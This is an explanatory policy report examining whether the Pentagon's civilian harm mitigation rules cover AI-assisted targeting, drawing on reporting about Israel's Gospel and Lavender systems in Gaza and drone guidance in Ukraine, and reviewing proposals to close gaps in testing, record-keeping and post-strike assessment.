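# Applying the Pentagon's civilian harm rules to AI-enabled targeting

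## What do the Pentagon's civilian harm rules require, and do they cover AI?

The US Defense Department, also titled the Department of War since September 2025, uses the term civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) for its work to prevent, assess, investigate and respond to harm that its operations cause to civilians. An action plan of August 2022 and a standing instruction of December 2023 govern this work. Researchers, civilian-protection groups and members of Congress have since proposed that the department apply these rules explicitly to artificial intelligence (AI) that helps select and approve targets. The rules contain no duty specific to AI, but they already cover strikes planned with its help because they apply to the use of force whatever tools the military uses.

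### Origins and structure of the rules

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber. Later that year, New York Times investigations of US air strikes in Iraq and Syria, based partly on the military's own records, found repeated failures to identify targets correctly. In January 2022 the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, ordered his staff to produce a plan, which became the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022). The plan names none of these strikes, although it builds on "investigations and reviews of specific incidents".

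The plan has 11 objectives and 133 actions over fiscal years 2022 to 2025, and an initial request for 166 staff posts. It set up a steering committee of senior officials and ordered the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gathers expertise and lessons on civilian harm for the whole department. It also called for a permanent policy to continue the work after the plan's tasks were complete. That policy, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), or DoD Instruction 3000.17, took effect on 21 December 2023 (some later writing gives the year as 2024).

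Two statutes underlie both documents. Section 936 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, makes a senior civilian official responsible for the department's policy on civilian casualties. It appears in the US Code as a note to section 134 of Title 10. The instruction cites this law as its basis and takes from it duties including keeping a public channel for reports of civilian harm (paragraphs 2.1.c and 2.17.o). The other statute, section 184 of Title 10, requires the department to operate the Center of Excellence. The instruction describes the Center's work at length in its section 6 but does not cite that law. A Secretary of Defense can rewrite or cancel an instruction, but only Congress can repeal a statute. A later section covers how far the department carried out the plan.

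### The targeting process, step by step

Paragraph 1.2.d(5) of the instruction requires every part of the department to take civilian harm into account throughout the targeting process and the planning that precedes it. The targeting process runs from finding and vetting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result.

The sequence begins with knowledge of what the action plan calls the civilian environment, meaning the population and the infrastructure, services and systems it depends on. The department concedes in the plan that targeting staffs historically concentrated on effects on the enemy and put fewer resources into understanding this environment. Paragraph 2.6 of the instruction therefore makes the under secretary for intelligence responsible for gathering and sharing information about population density, daily patterns of life and the location of civilian objects (buildings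 and other things that are not lawful military targets). The sources include aid organisations and public material as well as intelligence agencies. Planners must then use this information in every phase of an operation, "where relevant and to the extent practicable" (3.2.c(3)).

Paragraph 3.2.a lists seven planning steps, from initiation to the written order, and requires attention to civilian harm at each. Paragraph 3.2.b requires forces to comply with the law of war, which includes taking feasible precautions in attack. It encourages but does not require further measures, which commanders *should* take "as they deem appropriate", such as looking for an alternative to a lawful but risky attack, requiring firmer identification of a target than the law of war requires, or choosing a munition that the crew can abort after launch.

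The instruction is more demanding about target development, the stage at which staff turn a suspicion about a place or person into a file that an officer can approve. The combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must set criteria for positive identification. These criteria must cover the sources of an identification and the degree of certainty about where a target is and what it is used for (3.2.c(5)(a)). The commands must also maintain no-strike lists, estimate collateral damage, and make efforts to reduce misidentification, "including from cognitive bias" (3.2.c(5)(e)). The instruction gives the example of red teaming, in which an independent group argues against the staff's conclusions. The Joint Staff must standardise the terms for levels of certainty so that analysts and the officers who read their work understand them the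 same way (2.15.l).

The instruction adds little about the strike itself. Commands must adjust an ongoing operation when they receive new information about civilians, to the extent practicable (3.2.c(6)). They must also report and archive data on their strikes in a form that can support a later review (2.17.e).

Most of the procedural detail concerns what happens after possible civilian harm. When a command learns that its operations may have killed or injured civilians, it must promptly open a civilian harm assessment, unless it orders an investigation instead (4.2.b). The information may come from its own units, an aid group or social media. Each combatant commander sets the threshold for assessing damage to property alone (4.2.c). Either a specialist civilian harm assessment cell or a unit that the commander assigns first compares the report with records of US operations around the same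 time and place (4.4.a). If no operation fits, the reviewers may recommend closing the matter. Otherwise, the assessors consider all reasonably available information, and nobody directly involved in the event may take part (4.5.a).

Assessors must decide whether US operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians. When evidence is thin, a report meets this standard under paragraph 4.2.f(2) if there is reason to believe that US operations injured or killed civilians and the other available information does not give greater reason to believe the opposite. Assessors do not need imagery, and missing information therefore does not automatically count in the military's favour. The same paragraph states that concluding that civilians were harmed is not a finding of wrongdoing, which presumably makes it easier for a command to reach that conclusion.

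A commander may order an investigation when an assessment has left questions open, when misconduct may have contributed to the harm, or when the case is complex enough to warrant one (4.6.a). A separate directive requires credible information about a possible law-of-war violation to be reported up the chain of command (4.5.e).

The rules give commanders more discretion over responding to victims than over public reporting. Commanders determine "whether, how, and when" to offer acknowledgement, condolence payments, medical care, repairs or other responses (5.2.e). Each combatant command must publish, at least quarterly, the new incidents, the pending reviews and the results of completed ones (5.3.a and b). A commander can still withhold material to protect classified information, a pending investigation or a confidential source, or to avoid amplifying disinformation (5.3.c to f).

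Finally, commands must put lessons into practice (2.17.f), and the assessment cells must look for patterns across incidents and share them with current operations staff and the Center of Excellence (4.8.a(4)). To find these patterns, the cells depend on the minimum data that paragraph 4.7.b lists for every case: date, location, type of operation, munitions, a description of the target, the units and platforms involved, estimated casualties and lessons learned.

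### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI can enter this process through decision-support systems or autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, but a person makes the decision. The US military's main decision-support platform is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. These systems are used mostly in the early steps, where they can sort imagery, flag a building, rank possible targets or propose a weapon. They can also help assess the damage after a strike. An autonomous weapon system is used in the strike itself. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

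With decision support, a person approves every target, and the danger lies in how that person uses the software's suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead an officer to approve a wrong suggestion, or an analyst to overlook a family in a house because the software did not flag anyone there. An approval step protects civilians only if the person approving has the time, information and inclination to disagree.

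The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The policy therefore covers target-recognition software aboard an armed drone. It is much less clear whether it covers software at a headquarters that ranks buildings and passes the list to an officer.

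The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people sometimes think it does. The version in force before 2023 neither prohibited them nor required a "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That version required a demanding review by senior officials before anyone developed such a weapon, with some exemptions. The 2023 rewrite kept that approach. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, but still forbade nothing outright.

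The directive's central standard is that operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan explained that this does not mean constant control and that the phrase has no formal definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. More importantly for targeting software, Tan wrote that AI now automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that definitions built around the weapon itself fit these uses poorly.

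A revision of Directive 3000.09 may change this. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Section 3(a) requires the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it since. The memorandum's stated aims are the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and consistency with a policy of faster adoption. It contains no instruction to bring decision support under the directive or to connect it with the civilian harm rules.

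### What the rules contain on AI

Paragraph 1.1.b of the instruction applies the rules to all military operations that involve the use of force under rules of engagement and can result in civilian harm. It excludes detention operations and activities outside hostilities, such as guarding bases or protecting officials. Neither exclusion depends on the technology used. If an AI system suggests a house as a target and an aircraft then bombs it, the duties to identify the target, estimate the damage and assess reported casualties apply just as they would if an analyst had found the house without AI.

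But the instruction never mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or automation. The two closest references treat technology as a way to reduce harm. One is a direction to develop "tools that can aggregate and integrate information from various sources" (2.4.b, repeated in 2.5.b and 2.13.f), and the other mentions advice on "existing and emerging technologies" that could help to reduce harm (2.4.e).

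The action plan also presents AI as a possible aid in the one action where it appears. Action 4.n calls for a report on systems that could improve the department's ability to mitigate civilian harm, including "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence/machine learning and augmented reality". It lists the department's chief digital and AI office among those that should help. Action 4.i mentions an intelligence database with "Machine-assisted" in its name, but the action concerns what information about civilians should go into the database. The plan never describes AI as a possible cause of harm.

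Leaving AI out of the rules is defensible, because a rule that names no technology does not go out of date when the technology changes. An instruction written around the AI of 2023 would already look old. This argument works well for duties that depend on the outcome, such as counting the dead, but it is weaker where a duty depends on particular information that nobody is required to collect, which happens in three places.

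One gap is in testing. The instruction directs the department's research and acquisition chiefs to build civilian harm objectives into system safety reviews (2.4.d and 2.5.d). The corresponding Action 4.k covers features of future weapons, such as a way to abort after launch or to scale down an explosion. A useful test of targeting software would measure, for instance, how often it labels a civilian building as military in the kind of city where the military means to use it, and how often analysts catch the mistake. Neither document calls for such a test. The White House memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI in national security, but it defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which need not include any measure of harm to civilians.

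The rules also leave a gap in record-keeping. Action 4.j calls for command systems that capture "the digital footprint of operations" to support later reviews, and paragraph 2.17.e of the instruction sets a related duty to archive. Read broadly, "digital footprint" would include an AI system's outputs, but nothing requires a command to keep the records investigators would most need: what the software suggested, its stated confidence, the data behind the suggestion, and what the officer did in response.

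The third gap is in the assessment. Assessors must identify and document the causes of harm (4.2.a(2)), and a diligent assessor might ask whether software proposed the target, but no provision requires them to ask. The minimum data in paragraph 4.7.b do not include this information either, since "platforms participating" most naturally means aircraft, ships and vehicles. A completed file could therefore record that the military misidentified a building but not where the error began. A software fault may recur across dozens of strikes, and an assessment cell looking for patterns could not find it without knowing which strikes had used the software.

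The rule on independence keeps people who took part in a strike from assessing it, but it does not stop assessors from relying on the same system that suggested the target.

The texts cover automation bias more fully. It is a kind of cognitive bias, so the red-teaming provision already applies to it, and Objective 5 of the action plan adds training and analytic techniques to counter such biases. But the only bias the plan names is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Red teams trained to challenge an analyst's reasoning would need access to an AI system's data, and different skills, to challenge its reasoning.

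Some of these gaps could be closed without changing the instruction. Paragraph 2.14.e already calls for joint guidance to the armed services with a minimum list of questions for investigators, and a question about AI could be added to that list. A later section describes proposed amendments and bills, which take other routes.

### Legal force

Paragraph 1.3 limits the instruction's legal effect outside the department. The instruction helps the armed forces implement the law of war, and goes further only "as a matter of policy". It says that its requirements do not reflect a view that treaty or customary international law demands them, and that it should not be cited as evidence of such a view (1.3.c). It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its personnel (1.3.d). The action plan's first footnote has a similar disclaimer.

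The instruction binds people in the chain of command, and an officer who ignores a requirement it states with "will" is disregarding department policy. The law of war binds that officer separately, whether or not AI is used. But a family that loses its home because a target was misidentified cannot use the instruction to force an assessment, obtain the records of the software involved or claim compensation.

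## What did reporting from Gaza and Ukraine show about AI targeting?

The case for writing AI into the Pentagon's rules draws mostly on Israel's war in Gaza. After Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military bombed Gaza much faster than in any earlier war there, and journalists reported that AI decision-support systems supplied many of the targets. Much of this reporting comes from one Israeli journalist, Yuval Abraham, and from intelligence officers who spoke to him anonymously. Reporting from Ukraine mostly concerns drones that steer themselves, which raise a different problem.

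### Three systems in Gaza

The Israeli military's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) produces lists of buildings to attack. On 2 November 2023 the military acknowledged using it, in a statement about "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Later that month +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, added accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the system processed more data than any number of analysts could and recommended, among other things, the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. A person looked at each target before a strike but did not need to spend long on it. One source from the unit that prepares targets said superiors judged staff by how many they produced.

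The military said it struck more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war and 15,000 in the first 35. In 2014 it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days. These totals do not separate targets the software proposed from those analysts found themselves. The closest to an official measure of the software's output came from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said the system generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war. In earlier years the military had sometimes produced 50 in a year.

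Lavender rates people instead of buildings. Abraham (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that officers could adopt its list without examining the intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure that Abraham says came from a manual check of several hundred names. Fortune (2024) described Lavender's ratings as scores from 1 to 100. It noted that the account named no source and that Fortune could not verify the claims.

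A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted the military when they entered their family homes. The officers told Abraham that the military usually bombed these homes at night, with the family inside, because the target was easier to find there.

### The evidence and the denials

The Israeli military disputes most of this. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to a New Yorker article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms from AI. It added that its rules require analysts to make "independent examinations" of each target. It also told the Guardian that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

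The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. The officers Abraham interviewed also said that a person approved each strike, and a database that ranks people can work as a target list if officers treat it as one. The accounts differ mainly on what the reviewer did. In October 2023, analysts may not have made the checks that the written rule required, and other officers may have taken longer than the 20 seconds one officer remembered.

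Outside experts have had little other evidence. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an early commentary from the London defence think tank, judged it unlikely that the Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as reported. RUSI's later commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Both can be right, since a fairly crude program can still produce a long list of targets quickly. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the three systems and a fourth, which used mobile phone data to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza, but it could not document when, where or how extensively the military used them.

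Little of the evidence published since then concerns the software directly. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that in May listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths at the time, which would make named fighters about 17% of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures.

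In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *NAZA*, an article about the film, explained that the film's title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer told them that in hundreds of cases he had known a family was at home in the evening and had cleared the bombing anyway. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that another described "mass killing on an industrial scale". The film has more witnesses than the 2024 article but does not independently confirm it, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in his earlier articles.

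The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the allegations on 11 September and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had even served. By 1 October its objection was narrower. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reported that the military now called the witnesses junior intelligence personnel whose accounts were uncorroborated. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military also denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. The military told The Jerusalem Post that trained people make the decisions (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*).

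### What a 20-second check can catch

A simple calculation shows why human approval may add little. Suppose that Lavender's list held 30,000 names, somewhat fewer than the reported maximum, that 10% were wrong, and that an officer looked at each name once, for 20 seconds. The list would contain 3,000 misidentified people, and the entire review would take about 167 hours. Ten officers could finish it in just over two eight-hour shifts, each checking 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Spending half an hour on each name would take 15,000 hours.

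What the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. An officer who confirms only that a target is male can remove women from the list, but cannot tell a militant from a civilian man who shares the militant's name or once used his phone. To catch that mistake, the officer would have to read the underlying intelligence, which the sources said was optional. The work also encourages automation bias, because nine names in ten are correct and an officer may never learn which ones were wrong.

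In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a sharply critical essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argued that once approvals take seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. That seems right if the officers' account is accurate. The identification rules in the Pentagon's instruction would not clearly prevent such approvals in a US command, since they set no minimum review time and do not require the reviewer to see the data behind a software suggestion.

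The figure of 3,000 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because nobody outside the military knows how many people on the list the military attacked or how many errors officers caught. The 10% also includes both people with no connection to an armed group and people with a loose one. And the calculation leaves out everyone killed beside a correctly identified target. If each strike on a listed person killed one bystander, bystander deaths would outnumber deaths of misidentified people by ten to one. Even a perfectly accurate list could lead to very large numbers of civilian deaths.

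### Other causes of civilian deaths

The number of bystanders killed depended heavily on limits that commanders set. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* makes the best case for the military. A force should estimate collateral damage before a strike, and even Abraham's 2024 report described that estimate as a condition for bombing a person whom Lavender had marked. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told the newspaper that AI can help planners choose a weapon or a direction of attack that spares the building next door.

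But how well an estimate protects people depends on the limit that commanders apply to it. One source told +972 Magazine that a directive known as "Collateral Damage 5" let officers strike any target if they expected to kill five civilians or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that such strikes were not always approved then, and that a senior enemy commander had to be in the house. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the 2023 war, the military allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. People in the chain of command had set that number, although Dawn's headline, *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024), attributed the permission to AI.

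Other choices made the strikes deadlier. According to Abraham's report, in the copy held by the AI Incident Database, the army dropped unguided "dumb" bombs on the homes of people Lavender had marked, and software miscounted the civilians inside. The air force also stopped firing small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". It bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, and half were what it called power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said it struck these partly to put pressure on Hamas through the population. One source said officers sometimes settled for a rough phone location to save time.

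Gaza is also crowded, and Hamas fights from within it. The intelligence officers who criticised the bombing to +972 Magazine also said that Hamas had deliberately dug tunnels under homes and roads and in many cases had tried to stop civilians from leaving. A strike on a tunnel can bring down the houses above it, whether an analyst or a program found the tunnel.

Comparing the 2023 war with the one in 2021 gives a rough sense of how much each factor mattered, because the military already had its target-generating AI in 2021. That year it struck 1,500 targets in 11 days, about 136 a day, and about 260 Palestinians died. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war it struck almost 430 a day, and by 11 November the UN's figures showed 11,078 dead. The number of targets per day had tripled, while deaths per target had risen more than fourfold, from about 0.17 to 0.74. Faster target production directly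 explains only the rise in targets. The deadlier strikes have more to do with the choice of buildings and weapons and the number of people inside. These effects can't be fully separated, because Lavender and Where's Daddy? also directed strikes towards occupied homes, and the 2023 deaths include people killed by ground forces.

AI could still have been necessary for a campaign of this size. According to intelligence sources, the air force ran out of useful targets within weeks in 2014 and 2021. Looser strike rules do less damage when there are few targets to apply them to. Ben Daniel, who thinks AI gave Israel's leaders the means to do what they already intended, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff explained that he did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets."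 Ben Daniel takes this as evidence of a target shortage that AI filled. It could equally suggest that the government would have pressed for heavy bombing even without the software.

Gaza's health authorities now count more than 73,000 dead, and Israeli officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January 2026, but neither count records how the military found its targets. Only the military's own logs could show which strikes began with a software suggestion, what the reviewer saw, and how often a different reviewer would have rejected the suggestion. The lack of those logs also limits outside legal judgments. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. That finding depends on the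 accuracy of published accounts of how officers used the system.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, the AI that attracts the most attention is inside the weapon. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target. Manufacturers have added software that tracks a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

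The drone's software may lose the marked vehicle and follow another, or a civilian may walk into view after the pilot has lost the link and can no longer call the drone off. This risk differs from the one in Gaza because nobody relies on the drone's software to decide who is a militant.

Software that combines battlefield data is closer to the Gospel. Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map, and Palantir, which built Maven, also supplies the country with software. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though Palantir has a commercial interest in that claim. Reporting from Ukraine has produced no testimony about how people review the software's suggestions comparable to that of the officers who spoke to Abraham.

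Evidence that AI has made the war in Ukraine more or less dangerous for civilians is weak. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, and attributed most of these casualties to Russian forces. But pilots generally fly these drones by live video, and the count does not show whether guidance software was running.

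### How US rules bear on either war

The Pentagon's rules bind only the US Defense Department. An Israeli officer who approves a person as a target in 20 seconds does not violate them, nor does a Ukrainian drone pilot. The rules can affect these wars only through US cooperation with Israeli and Ukrainian forces, which includes weapons, training and intelligence.

In its 2023 instruction, the Department of Defense committed to encouraging and helping allies and partners to adopt their own civilian harm practices (1.2.d(11) and (12)). The main tool is a baseline assessment, in which a combatant command examines a partner's "ability, willingness, norms, and practices" in preventing and responding to civilian harm, including its past record (2.1.n). Officials must then use the assessment in decisions about security cooperation and its funding (2.1.o). Based on the assessment, they may offer training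 or other support in addition to, or instead of, what they first proposed (2.2.e). Agreements to transfer weapons should also reflect an understanding that the recipient will first give assurances about its willingness and ability to protect civilians (2.2.f). The instruction also requires guidance on how the department responds when a partner's forces reportedly harm civilians (2.1.m).

A baseline assessment could cover AI without any change to this text, because how carefully a partner reviews its software's suggestions is one of the partner's practices. That review matters to the United States when the partner then drops American bombs. But these paragraphs don't require the Defense Department to refuse a transfer after a bad assessment. Its role in arms transfers is to support the State Department in weighing the partner's record (2.2.c).

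Timing also limited the provisions' possible effect in Gaza. The instruction took effect more than ten weeks into the war, after the early period that the officers in Abraham's reporting described. However, the 2022 action plan had already called for baseline assessments.

The department has published no such assessment of Israel, and there is no public evidence that one affected an arms transfer. In a May 2024 report to Congress, required by a separate presidential memorandum, the Biden administration said it was reasonable to assess that Israel had used US weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law. But it accepted Israel's assurances as credible. That month President Biden also held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because of Israel's plans to attack Rafah. President Trump released the bombs in January 2025 and cancelled the memorandum a month later.

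Josh Paul, who worked on arms transfers at the State Department, resigned in October 2023, saying that officials were rushing weapons to Israel without the human rights debate that other countries' requests received. Civilian-protection advocates have since made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's rules, arguing that the department asked little of Israel while promising higher standards for its own forces. An unpublished baseline assessment may exist, but outsiders would have no way to check whether it considered the Gospel or Lavender.

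## What has been proposed to bring AI targeting under the rules?

Brianna Rosen, a fellow at the University of Oxford and the online journal Just Security, made proposals on AI targeting in three articles between October 2023 and August 2024. She had spent ten years in the US government, partly at the National Security Council, according to her Carnegie Council profile. She does not mention the action plan or the instruction in any of the articles, although the plan was more than a year old when the first appeared. Others explicitly linked AI targeting to the Pentagon's civilian harm rules in 2026. That year senators also introduced several bills on military AI, and committees in both chambers of Congress wrote AI provisions into the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill. These bills would improve testing and record-keeping but would change little about what happens after a strike harms civilians.

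### Rosen's proposals

*AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, Rosen's October 2023 article in Just Security, made four recommendations about US drone strikes. One was a single government-wide policy on AI in drone warfare, because Pentagon directives do not necessarily bind the intelligence agencies that help find and vet targets. The civilian harm instruction has the same limit, since it binds only the Defense Department.

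Her second recommendation was a two-person rule for all drone operations. The United States used such a rule in the Cold War to stop anyone from handling nuclear weapons alone. The rule guards well against a rogue or careless individual, but it is less certain to work against automation bias. Suppose each of two reviewers catches half of the wrong targets. If they work independently, a quarter of the errors get through. If both trust the same screen for the same reason, they miss the same errors and half get through, as with a single reviewer.

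Rosen also wanted drones to strike within seconds or minutes of a human approval, rather than days or months later, and never to hunt on their own for people on a pre-approved list. Her reason was accountability, since a longer gap makes it harder to trace a mistake to a person. A short gap would also protect bystanders, because people may enter an empty house after a strike on it is approved. Finally, she called for regular audits of the AI systems, which the instruction does not require, with the results going to members of Congress and a redacted version to the public.

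Two months later, in Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*, Rosen turned to Gaza and argued that militaries should use the time AI saves to protect civilians. They could pause operations, review targets more carefully and consider alternatives to a strike. She wanted this extra time before a strike is approved, which is consistent with her call for a short gap between approval and strike.

The article ends with twelve questions about Israel's systems. They include how many targets the software generates each day and what share the military approves, how long a person spends checking each one, how senior that person is, and how the error rate varies with conditions. They also cover whether Israel feeds US intelligence into the systems and whether it reviews its mistakes afterwards. Congress could put nearly all of them to a US command, but the answers would depend on records that the Pentagon's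 rules do not clearly require. As an example of what happens without such records, Rosen cites a 2021 report by JINSA, a US think tank, which said the Israeli military had not preserved its analysts' decisions to reject targets and so had no data to teach its algorithms what was not a target.

The main objection to slower review is that it hampers military operations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, said restrictive rules had once made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He also recalled planners saying in 2015 that they waited more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day.

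How long a command can spend reviewing each target depends on the kind of war. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift, a modest number for a campaign of that size. At 20,000 targets a day, the same review would take 1,250 people, but a command could spend less time on warships at sea and keep the longer review for buildings in towns. This calculation leaves out the harder problem of finding enough reviewers who know the area and have access to the underlying intelligence.

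Rosen has been consistent about the dangers but less so about the remedy. In October 2023 she warned that policy guidance is no substitute for law, citing a presidential memorandum on drone strikes and special operations raids that was not legally binding, contained many exemptions and could "secretly be suspended at any time". But in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (August 2024), she concluded that the solution may lie more in policy than in law. She considered a new treaty unlikely, and although existing law already governs how militaries use AI, the duty to conduct a legal review of new weapons would not necessarily cover software that only supports decisions.

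Rosen preferred to start from an international declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed. It is not binding, and it covers only military organisations, so an agency such as the CIA could help pick targets without following it. Rosen wanted to extend it to all defence-related uses of AI. She also reported a counterargument from the scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks it may sometimes be more responsible to add nothing to existing law, if stricter rules would give an adversary a decisive advantage.

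A Secretary of Defense can cancel the civilian harm instruction, so her 2023 warning applies to it as well. Anyone who wants to use the instruction to restrain AI has to accept this weakness or ask Congress to write the rules into statute.

### Proposals that build on the civilian harm rules

Wilbanks and Chappell made the most explicit proposal in July 2026, in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. They argued that human control over AI targeting depends on more than a final approval, and that the military should align its AI tools with its existing processes for civilian harm. During target development, this would mean testing whether a tool can detect civilians, protected buildings and patterns of daily life, and whether it presents them in a way that helps an officer act.

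Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure the risk to civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell noted that in early tests of the Maven Smart System, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. But even a program that found every tank in a town could fail to notice the civilians there. A test would need to count both the civilian buildings that the software labels as military and the civilians it misses near real targets.

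Wilbanks and Chappell also want an assessment of a system's likely impact on civilians before the military deploys it, and reviews of AI's part in any harm after a strike. The impact assessment would be a new step, but the reviews would only require adding a question about AI to the existing civilian harm assessments.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a narrower pass-or-fail test. Targeting software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, was present. Before deployment, the combatant commander would also have to confirm that testers had validated the system for the region's aid groups and civilian conditions.

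An emblem test gives a clear result, which a general standard for detecting civilians would struggle to do. But it would protect relatively few people, since most civilians live in houses without an emblem. Aid groups also use many logos of their own, and an enemy may misuse protected signs, as the article concedes. The commander's confirmation might matter more, because it addresses software trained on data from a different war. The article suggests that programs trained to spot car bombs may have contributed to the 2021 Kabul strike and a similar strike in Lebanon in 2023, since the victims in both cases had been loading water jugs into cars. The risk is plausible, although the article offers no evidence that an algorithm nominated either car and acknowledges that no outsider can know.

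Other proposals would use AI to reduce civilian harm. A former member of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence argued for this in *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, published by Just Security in March 2026. The article says that militaries collect enormous amounts of data about their enemies and very little about civilians. The Pentagon's AI budget for fiscal year 2026 was more than $13 billion, but the author found no programme in it dedicated to civilian protection. The action plan had called for a report on AI for protecting civilians, and the author thinks this technology could have been developed under the plan and at the Center.

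During planning, the proposed software tools could model how losing a power station would affect hospitals and water supplies. During target development, they could update no-strike lists continuously and prompt analysts to question their assumptions. After a strike, they could help assessors review reports of harm faster.

Palantir has already demonstrated software that searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a proposed target, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The military user chooses the distance, the number of checks and most of the databases, but the software always checks the global no-strike list. That list can be out of date, so the company also sees a use for phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups.

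A search like this can reveal a clinic that a tired analyst would have missed. It can also give false reassurance, because a hurried officer may take an empty result to mean that the building is empty, when it means only that the databases contained nothing. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told the magazine that AI could improve militaries' record on civilian casualties, but saw a tension between its speed and the need to assess carefully who is there. Deptula welcomed such tools for wars like the one in Afghanistan but doubted that they would apply in a war against China, where he expects important targets to be far from civilians. The action plan, however, describes its measures as suitable for large wars too.

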